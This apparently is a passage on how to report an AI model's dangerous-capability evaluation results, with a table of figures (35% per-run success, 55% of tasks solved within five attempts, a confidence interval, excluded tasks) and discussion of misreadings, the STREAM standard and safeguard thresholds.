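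| We ran the frozen configuration five times on each of 40 test tasks that nobody had used in development. | The rate has no selection bias from the search. | Yes |
| It succeeded in 70 of 200 runs (35%), with up to 50 million tokens and one answer per run. | This is the success rate for a single long attempt, without any chance to correct a wrong answer. | Yes |
| The 95% interval is 23% to 47%, allowing for differences between tasks. | The rate on similar tasks could be well above or below 35%. | Yes |
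| Within 2 million tokens, 24 of the same 200 runs had succeeded (12%). The model did not know its limit. | Cheap attempts work much less often. Each doubling of the budget added about five points on average. | No |
| It solved 22 of the 40 tasks at least once (55%). | An attacker who can make five attempts and recognise success could solve about half of such tasks. | No |
| We dropped two of the original 42 tasks because their servers never started. Counting them as failures gives 33%. | The exclusion made little difference to the rate. | Yes |
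| An outside institute received our plan before testing. It has seen the prompts, the scaffold and the transcripts, and confirms the numbers above. | Someone other than the developer has checked the details that the developer withheld. | No |

The original sentence was wrong as well as vague. The model succeeded in 35% of its runs, but it solved 55% of the tasks at least once. With a 35% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 35 of the 40 within five runs. It solved only 22, so its successes were concentrated in some tasks, and more attempts may not help much with the rest.

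Each essential line prevents a plausible misreading. Without the token limit, someone might compare the 35% with another model's score at 2 million tokens, when the fair figure to compare is 12%. Without the line about unseen test tasks, readers would suspect that 35% was just the best of 12 scores. Without the interval, readers who treated the 200 runs as independent would think the rate more precise than it is. The exclusion made little difference, but readers can know this only because the developer reported both rates.

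The other lines are essential for other claims. To argue that the model lacks some ability, the developer would have to describe the search in far more detail than one line allows. Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying would start with the 55%. To satisfy STREAM, the developer would also have to add, among other things, an example task, an explanation of the threat, and a human baseline, or else a reason for omitting the baseline and another point of comparison.

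If the developer had promised to add new safeguards once the model succeeded in 50% of runs, this record would not justify releasing the model without them. The interval's upper end is 47%, which leaves only three points for any improvement that users might find after release. If the developer had instead promised them once the model could solve half of the tasks within five attempts, it would already have to add them, because the model solved 55%.
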